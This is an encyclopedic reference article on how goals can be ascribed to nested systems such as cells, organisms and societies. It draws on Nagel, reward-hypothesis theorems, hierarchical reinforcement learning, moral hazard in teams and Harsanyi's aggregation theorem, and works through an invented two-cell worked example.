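# Where goals sit in systems made of other systems

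## What it means for a nested system to have a goal

A nested system is a system whose parts are themselves systems that might have goals. Examples include an animal, whose cells take in food, repair damage and divide, and a society of animals. People ascribe goals at all of these levels, as when they say that a bacterium swims towards oxygen, a swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate, or a state defends its borders. In a call for research on the subject, the John Templeton Foundation lists goal-directed processes from molecules and single cells up to social groups, "and perhaps populations and ecosystems". It leaves open whether one general theory could cover them all.

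Assigning goals to a nested system is difficult because its levels share the same material. An animal acts only through its cells, so the cells have to bring about whatever goal the animal has, and they may have goals of their own. These goals can conflict. A tumour cell that divides without limit multiplies for a while and then kills the animal. Similarly, an animal that eats all it can does well but may strip the pasture on which its herd depends. This raises the questions of whether one can work out the goal of the whole from the goals of its parts, and whether one can turn the goal of the whole into goals for the parts. "Whole" and "part" are relative terms, since an organism is a whole made of cells but also part of a society. A part that an observer treats as having goals is called a subagent.

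### Plasticity and persistence

We need some idea of when a system has a goal before we can ask how goals at different levels relate. The standard starting point is the philosopher Ernest Nagel's *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), which compares three views. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews them. On the intentional view, a process has a goal when an agent represents that goal in its mind and acts to reach it. This suits a person but not a tadpole turning into a frog. On the program view, which the biologist Ernst Mayr held, an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, encodes the goal and steers the process towards it. Nagel preferred a systems view, on which goal-directedness depends on how a system's parts are organised, whatever they are made of.

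Only the systems view of goals can apply at every level of a nested system. Cells have no intentions, so the intentional view applies only at levels well above them. A society has no genome of its own, so a genetic program cannot give it a goal.

Having a goal rests on two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome by different routes and from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour when something threatens to push it off course. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90%. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and together these changes restore the concentration.

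A marble in a bowl is a counterexample because it has both marks. It rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. To exclude such cases, Nagel added a condition he called orthogonality, roughly that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Bedau tests several versions of this condition. If the system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length and gravity pulls on the bob. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet passes. If those forces must also work in coordination, the kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds only to the water in the blood, not to the other. Nagel's last version required the system's own structure to produce the balance between disturbance and correction, as the governor of a steam engine does. But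 the marble's return also depends on structure, since shattering the bowl would end it.

Bedau concludes that no condition of this kind will work, because a definition that leaves out value cannot separate goals from resting points. Okasha has a more general doubt, because Nagel and Mayr both assumed that they already knew which processes were goal-directed and that these processes formed an objective class in nature, although "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology. Accepting that the marble is goal-directed is also a problem, as Nagel admitted, because the label would then cover nearly every process and distinguish nothing.

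Plasticity and persistence are therefore better treated as signs of a goal than as a definition of one. A system that lacks them is a poor candidate for having a goal, but a system that shows both may have no more of a goal than a marble does. The risk of seeing a goal where there is none grows at higher levels of organization. A fish population that returns to its usual size after a bad winter shows both plasticity and persistence, yet it is far from obvious that the population is aiming at anything.

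### Rewards and utilities

Nagel's marks don't provide a way to write down a goal. Researchers who study learning and choice commonly do this in two ways, both using numbers.

A reward function is a rule that gives a learner a number for each step of its behaviour. A rat in a maze might get 10 for reaching water and lose 1 for every turn it takes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the usual reading, in which the learner's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, typically with later rewards counting for less.

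A utility function instead scores outcomes so that an observer can describe a chooser as maximising the expected score, which is the average score weighted by how likely each outcome is. Doubling every score and adding seven leaves every choice unchanged, so, as Abel and Ho stress, the scores matter only through the order of preference they represent. The chooser doesn't have to contain the function. An observer can write one for a shopper who has never heard of utility functions, whereas a reward is a signal from which a learner learns.

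### Two senses of "compositional"

People who call goals compositional often mean that a single mind can combine goals or break them into parts. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury. The runner can combine these into the goal of running the marathon without getting injured, and will then still train but lengthen the practice runs only gradually. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats goals in the same way when it breaks the goal of ending hunger into cooking and gathering ingredients, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) formalises the idea for a single agent whose goals combine in sequence or as alternatives.

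In composition across levels, the goals belong to different systems, one of which contains the others. Goals are compositional in this sense if the parts' goals and the way the parts are organised together determine the goal of the whole. A runner with two goals weighs them and strikes a balance, but there may be nobody who does that for the goals of a cell and its organism.

*Goal Assembly as a Formalism of Evolvable Design* (Czégel, 2025) gives a formal example built from goal variables. A goal variable is a list of the states that a component can be relied on to reach. If two components have *m* such states each, they have *m*² combinations together, and a composition rule determines which of those are goal states of the pair. In one of Czégel's illustrations, *m* of them are. The pair is then itself a goal variable, so the same step can join it to another pair, and this can be repeated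 at higher levels. Czégel does not model how a component reaches its states, and he expects that researchers may have to learn the composition rules from experiments or simulations. If the components evolve in their own right, selection on the collective, a component's own interest within the collective, and its interest as a free-living thing can each push it in a different direction.

Combining the behaviour of a system's parts gives the behaviour of the whole, but it does not always settle what goal the whole has, even within one mind. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat that averages its best route to one pair of cheeses with its best route to another pair may walk straight to the cheese that both pairs share and miss the other two.

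### Two cells, two organisms and a pond

In an invented numerical example of the conflict between levels, an organism has two cells. Each cell either holds, meaning it does its work for the body, or divides. The organism's health, V, is 10 if both cells hold, 5 if one divides and 0 if both divide. Each cell's payoff is half of V, plus 3 if that cell divides.

Two such organisms share a pond. Healthier organisms eat more, so the pond's stock of food is 25 minus the sum of the two health scores. The last column of the table gives the stock when the other organism is at full health.

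| The two cells | Health V | Payoffs to the cells | Pond stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| One divides | 5 | 5.5 for the one that divides, 2.5 for the other | 10 |
| Both divide | 0 | 3 and 3 | 15 |

A cell that divides reduces the organism's health by 5 points. The cell bears half of that loss, 2.5 points, and gains 3 from dividing, so it comes out 0.5 ahead whatever the other cell does. Each cell therefore does better by dividing, but if both divide, each gets 3 points instead of the 5 it would get if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

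If we say the pond's goal is a high stock, then a cell that divides helps the pond even though it harms its organism. Each division adds 5 to the stock, which reaches its maximum of 25 when both organisms are ruined.

Each of the three ascriptions predicts what the cells will do. If each cell maximises its payoff, both cells divide. If the organism maximises V, both hold. If the pond maximises its stock, both divide. A cell cannot both divide and hold, so the ascriptions to the cells and to the organism cannot both be right unless the example changes, perhaps by adding a signal from the body that suppresses division.

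By Nagel's marks, too, the organism lacks a goal of health, since it shows no persistence: nothing in the example pushes V back up after a cell divides. V measures how well the organism is doing, but that alone does not make V a goal of the organism.

### Kulveit's missing formalism

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, claims that nobody has a good mathematical theory of agents made of agents, "at least as far as I know". He considers this gap critical in AI safety, the field he works in, but most of his examples are older than AI: corporations and their departments, states and their citizens, bodies and their cells. He uses "agent" to mean, roughly, anything that one can describe briefly and usefully by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The higher-level agent need not be stronger than its parts. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a weak agent made of students.

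In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit says he thinks game theory describes agents on the same level well, such as people dealing with people or countries with countries, but that the tools for describing relations between levels are poorer. Social choice theory, which studies how votes and other procedures combine individual preferences, only works upwards, from individuals to the group, and its output is usually something like a contract. A contract is not an agent, so one cannot apply the theory to it again.

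His hardest case is a cult. The members seem to lose some of their agency to the group, but they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions now match the cult's goals. A description in terms of utilities would show the members and the cult in agreement and leave out the problem, which is the members' apparent loss of agency.

Kulveit sets three requirements for a good theory:

- Objects at every level must be of the same type, so that the theory applies at any scale.
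- The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense.
- The objects must represent intentionality, that is, things like goals and beliefs.

Kulveit considers the existing candidates inadequate. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's way of dividing a world into an agent and its environment, have no place for goals, so they can't express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. A market and its traders influence each other, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too limited a form of interaction to capture, for instance, people who sabotage themselves. Czégel's goal variables would satisfy the first requirement but seem to fall short of the third, because they list reachable states and leave out beliefs.

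The claim rests only on Kulveit's own survey of the field, and he hedges it. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when knowledge about conflict was scattered across military handbooks, gambling and board games, and few people expected mathematics to unite it. The comparison makes a theory of nested agents easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that one exists. A commenter on the post objected that economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of a complex system but rarely for the whole. Kulveit replied that his problem is different because he wants to specify how an agent's values should develop, and he expects a mathematical specification to hold up better as the agent becomes more intelligent.

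### Four tests

This reference judges each account of goals by four tests of its own. They borrow from Kulveit but are not his list.

An ascribed goal passes the prediction test if it rules out some behaviour. "The organism's goal is to do whatever its cells do" fits every row of the table, so it predicts nothing. "The organism maximises V" rules out two of the three rows, so an observer could find it false. This test replaces Kulveit's requirement of intentionality, which would exclude cells from the start if read as requiring beliefs.

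Kulveit's first requirement, the same-type test, is that an account should describe a whole as the same type of thing as its parts. If it gives each cell a utility function, it should also give the organism one, so that the step from cells to organism can be repeated from organisms to pond. A vote among the cells fails this test because it produces only a decision, which has no goals of its own.

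The upward test requires the parts' goals and their organisation to fix the goal of the whole, so two observers who agree about the cells should also agree about the organism. In the example, they could easily disagree. One could take the organism's goal to be the total of its cells' payoffs, which is 10, 8 and 6 in the three rows and ranks them as V does. The other could take it to be the payoff of the worse-off cell, which is 5, 2.5 and 3 and ranks the row in which both cells divide above the row in which only one does. An account passes the test only if it gives a reason for using one rule rather than the other.

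The downward test is whether we can give each part a goal of its own so that the parts, by pursuing their goals, achieve the goal of the whole. The organism would pass easily if we could replace each cell's payoff with V, because dividing would then lower a cell's payoff by 5 points whatever the other cell did, and both cells would hold. The same change would work in the pond, but two organisms that both pursued the highest possible stock would have to reduce their own health to zero.

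## Goals as rewards handed down to the parts

A system can hand its goal down to its parts by rewarding them for work that serves that goal, if the parts are learners that try to collect as much reward as possible. A firm does something like this when it pays its staff a bonus for sales. The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how learners find out by trial and error which actions bring reward.

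### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of the rewards that an agent receives.

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a desired policy, meaning a rule that picks one action for each situation. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a suitable reward by giving the learner 1 whenever it follows the policy and −1 whenever it does not. In the same way, one could say a marble has the goal of rolling downhill. An observer can fit a reward to any behaviour after watching it, so a reward passes the prediction test only if the observer chooses it beforehand.

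Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead. They take a goal to be a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
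- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana still does so if a coin toss may replace either of them with chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*.

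All the axioms except temporal γ-indifference come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, and those axioms alone guarantee a function *u* that scores histories. The reward for each step could be how much that step raises *u*, but a learner might have to remember its entire past to compute it. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for memory. If *h* is everything that follows step *t*, then *u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), where the reward *r*(*t*) depends only on the latest observation and action. Researchers call such a reward Markov. For example, suppose γ is 1 and a rat loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching water. If it turns twice and then reaches the water, it scores 8.

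Psychologists have found many cases in which people's choices break the conditions of utility theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a consistent goal and still pursue it badly. They also extend their theorem to the case where the preferences belong to a designer, who sends the learner its reward and may observe more than the learner does. A nested system needs this version, with the whole as the designer and the part as the learner.

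### Managers and sub-managers

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy in which every level learns from reward. Their program searches for a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. It divides the maze into quarters, divides each quarter again, and so on, with a component called a manager for each region. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search within the current region, but only the lowest level moves through the maze.

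The hierarchy follows two rules. The first, reward hiding, is that a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out the manager's order, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. The second is information hiding. A sub-manager has no information about the task its manager was given, and the manager's superior has no information about how the manager carries out that task. No component has to understand the overall goal or, at first, even its own orders. Each learns to maximise its own reward, and because every manager except the top one is rewarded for following a superior's orders, the system as a whole comes to pursue the top manager's goal.

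At first the program took longer to reach the goal than an ordinary learner with no hierarchy, because it wasted moves on impossible orders. Later it learned much faster, since one high-level decision could take it straight to another part of the maze. The same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They advise caution about the comparison because they did little to tune the programs.

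The scheme passes the same-type test, because managers and sub-managers are both reward maximisers and one can keep adding levels. In this maze it also does fairly well on the downward test, although the division into quarters led to a few detours. But only one manager is active at each level at a time, so the program is more like an animal that breaks a journey into stages than a body with many cells. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies For Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that is more like a body. Its manager receives reward from the environment and sends subgoals to several workers, which act simultaneously and earn reward for reaching them.

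Dayan and Hinton's managers have absolute power because their sub-managers get rewards from no one else. This makes handing down a goal much easier than it would be with parts that can benefit independently, as cells can.

### Tasks that no reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total and every other policy earns less.

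Their smallest interesting case has two situations and two actions, and the learner must choose each action in exactly one situation. For example, suppose a cell has a day shift and a night shift, and in each it either stores sugar or burns it. The organism needs the cell to store sugar in one shift and burn it in the other, in either order. Let the cell's reward be *a* for storing by day, *b* for burning by day, *c* for storing by night and *d* for burning by night.

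| Day | Night | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Burn | *a* + *d* | Yes |
| Burn | Store | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Store | Store | *a* + *c* | No |
| Burn | Burn | *b* + *d* | No |

The totals for the acceptable plans add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the totals for the unacceptable ones. If each acceptable plan earns 10, the unacceptable plans earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of the four numbers makes both acceptable plans better than both unacceptable ones.

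Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, most with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they found some tasks that no reward could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and return failure otherwise.

Giving the cell a little memory solves the problem of the two shifts. If its situation at night includes what it did by day, a reward of 1 for doing the other job at night is enough. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, since the value of storing at night depends on what came before. They note that Abel and colleagues later repaired the case by adding to the description of the situation. In general, though, the memory may have to cover the whole history, which can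 be more than a cell or any other limited learner can keep.

Memory doesn't help when two cells do the two jobs at the same time. If each cell earns reward only for its own job, the sums in the table still apply, with "first cell" and "second cell" replacing "day" and "night". The organism can still reward one cell for storing and the other for burning, because any single plan can be rewarded. But the organism must then either choose the plan itself or make each cell's reward depend on what the other cell does.

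The right reward for a task can also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An organism that sends similar cells to different tissues might therefore have to reward them differently for the same task.

Other goals violate the conditions of utility theory however much the learner remembers. Suppose a body aims to grow as fast as it can while keeping its average safety score at or above zero. Option A gives growth of 1 and safety of 0, option B gives growth of 3 and safety of −1, and option C gives growth of 0 and safety of 1. The body prefers A to B, because B breaks the safety limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the body gets the option it chose or C. Choosing A gives average growth of 0.5 and safety of 0.5, while choosing B gives average growth of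 1.5 and safety of 0. Both choices now meet the limit, so the body prefers B because it gives faster growth. This reversal violates the independence condition, under which mixing both options with C in the same proportion should not change which one the body prefers.

Bowling and colleagues construct a case of the same kind and conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. The theorem still holds, but the reward hypothesis then uses "goal" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out a similar restriction, that a reward cannot represent goals involving incomparable or incommensurable values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies three further classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

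How much this matters depends on the whole system. A reward can express everything a body needs to regulate its water content, but it might not express everything a society needs to weigh justice against mercy, if there is no rate at which the society would trade one for the other.

### Rewarding the order or the result

Even when the whole system has a suitable reward, how to reward its parts is not obvious. Marvin Minsky gives an example in *Local Responsibility*, a chapter of *The Society of Mind*. Alice, who owns a wholesale store, asks her manager Bill to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman Charles to sell more radios. Charles wins a large, profitable order, but radios are in short supply and the firm cannot deliver them. It is unclear whether Charles should get a reward.

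Under what Minsky calls the local scheme, Charles should be rewarded because he did what his supervisor asked. Under the global scheme he gets no reward, because his work did not serve the firm. Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding is a local scheme. Minsky explains that local reward is easy to arrange, since it depends only on a part and its supervisor, and that all the parts can improve at their own jobs at once. Global reward requires a way of tracing which parts contributed to the final result, and parts that are rarely rewarded learn slowly. But Charles might learn under the global scheme to check the stock himself, so Minsky thinks that scheme suits cases where mistakes are dangerous or there is plenty of time.

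Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of all the policies that the division allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy earns the most it can of that subtask's own reward, given how the subtasks below it behave.

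In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. If the reward for the subtask "leave the room" is the same for both doors, the robot takes the nearer one. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. A robot that starts 3 moves from the upper door and 1 from the lower would therefore take 7 moves in total instead of 5, even though it completes each subtask in the fewest possible moves.

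The programmer can fix this by adding a bonus for the state in which a subtask ends, here −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. The robot then compares −5 with −7 and takes the upper door. With the right bonuses, local reward produces the best overall behaviour, as long as each subtask has all the basic actions. But the programmer must know what each door is worth, which depends on the rest of the task. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses and corrects them repeatedly, but notes that it may take as long as solving the task without subtasks.

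A programmer may also prefer recursive optimality because each subtask can then be learned without regard to its context, so a robot that has learned to leave a room can use that skill for any destination. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) makes the same comparison for a driver's choice of exit and concludes that each kind of optimality is useful in different cases. In MAXQ, a designer can also give a subtask only the details of the wider task that affect its choice.

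For any fixed policy, MAXQ splits the value of the whole task into pieces that add up exactly to that value. In Dietterich's taxi example, a driver receives a reward of 20 for delivering a passenger and penalties totalling 10 for the moves, the pick-up and the drop-off, which gives a net value of 10. MAXQ divides this into −1 for the move to the passenger, −1 for completing the pick-up and 12 for completing the rest of the trip. But the parts may not find the best policy if each is optimized only for its own piece.

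### Two cells on one budget

In the two-cell organism, unlike the robot and the taxi, a cell can gain by working against the whole. The organism's health, V, is 10 when neither cell divides. Each cell that divides lowers V by 5 and gains 3 for itself. Suppose the organism distributes all of V to its cells as rewards. The shares may be unequal and may change with V.

A cell will hold while the other holds only if its share at V = 10 is at least 3 more than its share at V = 5. For neither cell to divide, the two shares together must therefore be at least 6 higher at V = 10. But they always add up to V, which is only 5 higher, so no rule for splitting V can work.

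*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) considers teams that divide exactly what they produce among their members, each of whom chooses how much effort to make from a continuous range. It proves that no sharing rule based only on total output can make the best combination of efforts an equilibrium, a state where no member gains by changing only its own effort. At the best combination, the burden to a member of a little more effort equals what that effort adds to output. A member therefore has a reason to make that last effort only if it receives everything the effort adds, and two members cannot both receive all of it.

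In calculus terms, this means that each share must rise by 1 for every extra unit of output, although all the shares together can rise by only 1. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and a rule can have jumps. A full proof covers the jumps by adding up what the members must lose if output falls short, as in the two-cell example. The result also depends on effort varying continuously. With only two choices, an even split can work. If a cell gained only 2 by dividing, losing 2.5 from its half of V would deter it.

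There are several ways to avoid this problem, and each drops one of the assumptions. The table shows the cells' rewards under three of these approaches, excluding the gain of 3 from dividing.

| Payment to each cell | Both hold | One divides | Both divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of V | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| V minus 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | −5 and −5 |
| The cell's own contribution | 5 and 5 | 5 for the one that holds, 0 for the other | 0 and 0 |

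If each cell receives all of V, a cell that divides loses 5 and gains 3, so neither divides. But the rewards then total 20, and the organism has only 10 to give.

Subtracting a fixed 5 from each cell's reward lowers the total reward to 10 and leaves what a cell loses by dividing unchanged. But if a cell divides anyway, V is 5 and the cells receive nothing, so 5 points of health go unused. In a firm, an outside owner can keep the surplus, which Holmstrom saw as an advantage of such firms over partnerships. The study notes *Holmstrom (1999)* point out that without such an owner, the team has to commit to destroying output after a shortfall, when everyone would rather renegotiate. An organism has no outside owner to keep the 5 points, and throwing them away damages the health it is trying to protect.

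Rewarding each cell for its own contribution avoids the waste. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied teams of learning programs, called this a difference reward. It is the value of the whole minus the value the whole would have had if the part had taken some standard action instead. If the standard action is dividing, a cell that holds gets 5 and a cell that divides gets 0, whatever the other cell does. Since 5 is more than 3, both hold.

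Holmstrom's result does not apply to difference rewards because they depend on what each cell did as well as on V. The organism must therefore observe its cells individually, since it cannot tell from V = 5 which of them divided. The rewards add up to V only because each cell adds a separate 5 points. If the organism needed both cells, so that V was 10 when both held and 0 otherwise, each cell would make a difference of 10 and the rewards would again total 20.

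Repetition offers another solution. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) mentions it alongside the outside owner: members who work together repeatedly can sustain cooperation through bonuses that it is in their own interest to keep paying. In a version without bonuses, the cells split V evenly in every round, and once one cell has divided, the other divides in every later round. A cell that always holds gets 5 per round, while a cell that divides gets 5.5 once and then 3 per round. Holding is better if the cell gives each round at least a fifth of the weight of the round before it. This works only if the cells meet again and can respond to what happened earlier.

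The budget is a problem only when rewards use up what the parts produce, as they do when a body hands out food or a firm hands out money. In a computer program a reward is just a number, so a programmer can send all of V to each of a thousand learners. But each learner will then have trouble detecting its own effect on V among the effects of the other 999, which is a reason to use difference rewards even there.

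### Combining the parts' policies

A system could instead divide its goal among its parts and combine the policies they learn. This generally goes wrong, as it did for Abel and Ho's rat among the cheeses, because the best policies for two separate goals may not combine into the best policy for both.

Suppose one part of an animal learns to find food and another learns to find water. A place on the left has 10 units of food and no water, a place on the right has 10 units of water and no food, and a place in the middle has 6 of each. The food policy goes left and the water policy goes right. The middle is the best choice for food and water together, with 12 units, but any mixture of the two policies leads only to the left or the right and collects 10.

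Rewards can safely be added, and so can the amounts that one fixed policy earns from each. Maximising each reward separately and then adding the results can overstate what a single policy can earn. The best combined total is at most the sum of the separate best totals, and here it is 12 while the sum is 20. The policies that reach the separate best totals may also be no guide to the best combined policy.

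Policies do combine in some special cases. Emanuel Todorov found one in problems where a learner is penalized for departing from the course that events would take without it. The desirability of a situation is defined as *z* = e<sup>−*c*</sup>, where *c* is the lowest expected cost from there on. The equation for *z* is linear, so if the final desirabilities in a new task are a weighted sum of those in old tasks, the desirability of every earlier situation is the same weighted sum, and the best policy is a mixture of the old best policies. For example, a learner might have one policy for a left exit and one for a right exit, and be equally likely to drift to either. If a new task makes the left exit three times as desirable as the right, the best policy uses the left-exit policy three quarters of the time. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) applies Dietterich's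 division into subtasks to problems of this type.

Abel and Ho describe another case, in which Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues combine goals using "and", "or" and "not". Their learner estimates how well it can reach every possible end point, including those its current task does not reward. Once it has learned to fetch blue objects and to fetch square objects, it can fetch blue squares without further training, by taking the lower of the two estimates for each object.

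Both methods need tasks that share an environment and differ only in what the end points are worth. Combining goals with "and" picks out a single end point that fits both descriptions, so it would not help a rat that has to visit two cheeses. Both methods also use one learner that holds all the goals and can carry out any of the policies, which is a bigger obstacle for nested systems. A muscle cell cannot carry out a liver cell's policy, so an organism has no shared set of policies to mix.

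### Where the whole's reward comes from

Each of these schemes begins with a reward for the whole system. A programmer chose that reward for the maze, and an owner might choose one for a firm, but nobody chose one for a wild animal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that animals typically have no true reward function for a researcher to discover, because what an animal finds rewarding depends on its current goal. A rat prefers routes to food when it is hungry and routes to water when it is thirsty. In their view, the goal comes first, as a preference over experiences, and shapes both what the animal finds valuable and which situations it tells apart.

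A defender of rewards can reply that hunger and thirst are part of the rat's situation, so one reward function covers both, and that evolution supplied that function. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) gives this reply, if the reward hypothesis is true of people, but adds that it is not obvious on what basis our bodies generate the reward.

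Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made the evolutionary idea precise by imagining a search over reward functions. For each candidate, a learner spends its life pursuing that reward, and a separate measure of fitness scores the life. The best reward function is the one whose learners score highest on average across a range of environments. In one simulation, fitness counted only the time the learner was not hungry, but the learner could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function they found also took thirst into account, although the fitness measure did not include it.

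Fitness and reward are therefore different. The learner pursues its reward and need not represent fitness at all, so fitness is not the learner's goal, even though the search explains where the reward came from.

The explanation does not apply at every level. Selection can act on animals because they vary and reproduce in large numbers. The pond in the two-cell example has no offspring, so any goal it has of keeping its stock high must have come from somewhere else. Cells do reproduce inside the body, and selection among them favours those that divide. The cell's gain of 3 therefore has the same kind of origin as the organism's interest in health, which is one reason to doubt that an organism could ever have the absolute power of Dayan and Hinton's managers.

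The rewards given to the parts also do not reveal the goal of the whole. A firm that pays a bonus for selling radios may be seeking profit, or a larger market share at a loss. Two observers could agree about every bonus the firm pays and still disagree about its goal, so the reward account fails the upward test.

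## Goals as utility functions added up from the parts

A whole can reward its parts only if it already has a goal. The opposite approach describes each part with a utility function and adds these functions to get one for the whole. Its main support is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

Harsanyi's theorem builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about agents that choose between lotteries. Suppose an agent's preferences meet the conditions of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, which the theorem about rewards also uses. Then one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

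*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how to find a person's utilities. Suppose someone likes bananas most, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. If a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0, we can find the utility of a strawberry by offering a gamble that yields either a banana or a coconut. The strawberry's utility is the chance of a banana at which this person finds the gamble exactly as good as getting a strawberry for sure. Someone who would swap a strawberry for a 10% chance of a banana and a 90% chance of a coconut likes strawberries only slightly more than coconuts.

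The zero and unit of an agent's utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a utility of 5 for one agent can't be compared with a utility of 4 for another.

The payoffs in the two-cell organism can serve as utilities of this kind. A cell gets its highest payoff, 5.5, when it divides and the other holds, and its lowest, 2.5, when it holds and the other divides. If the payoffs are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, each cell gets 5/6 when both hold and 1/6 when both divide.

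### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked what a society ought to prefer, but his theorem applies to any whole with parts. It assumes that the whole and each of its parts maximise expected utility, and that the whole respects unanimity. This means that if every part finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the whole, and if at least one part also finds it better, the whole finds it better. Under these assumptions, the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, with positive weights.

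Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove it for two people, Ann and Bob, sharing out fruit. Let Ann's utility for an apple be *a* and Bob's for a strawberry be *s*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole's utility is 0 if both people get their worst fruit and 1 if both get their best. Let *w* be the whole's utility when Ann gets her best fruit and Bob gets his worst, and *v* its utility when Ann gets her worst and Bob gets his best.

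If Bob gets his worst fruit whatever happens, he has no preference, so the whole's preferences must match Ann's. Ann values an apple as much as a chance *a* of her best fruit, so an apple for Ann and the worst fruit for Bob is worth *aw* to the whole. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and the worst fruit for Ann is worth *sv*.

Now compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both their worst fruit.
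- In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob his worst fruit, while tails gives Bob a strawberry and Ann her worst fruit.

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Neither prefers one toss to the other, so the whole must be indifferent too. If the apple and the strawberry together are worth *x* to the whole, the first toss is worth *x*/2 and the second is worth (*aw* + *sv*)/2. These must be equal, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum.

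The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob, which Harsanyi did not state at first. The theorem holds without this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. The theorem also holds approximately when unanimity is slightly violated. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) weakens the unanimity conditions by a fixed amount and proves that the whole's utility is then within half that amount of some weighted sum.

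### What the theorem settles

Adding up utilities follows from fewer assumptions than any other rule for building a whole's goal from its parts' goals. Harsanyi's theorem can also settle disputes about which rule to use, such as whether the two-cell organism's goal is the total of its cells' payoffs or the payoff of the worse-off cell. Suppose a coin toss decides which cell divides while the other holds. Each cell then expects 4, more than the 3 it gets if both divide. But an organism that cared only about the worse-off cell would score either result of the toss at 2.5, so it would choose to have both divide, although both cells prefer the toss. The worse-off-cell rule therefore violates unanimity, and Harsanyi's theorem excludes it.

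Adding the cells' payoffs with equal weights works better, because the total always equals 6 plus 0.4 times the organism's health, V. A utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the total is the same utility function as V and represents the goal of health exactly.

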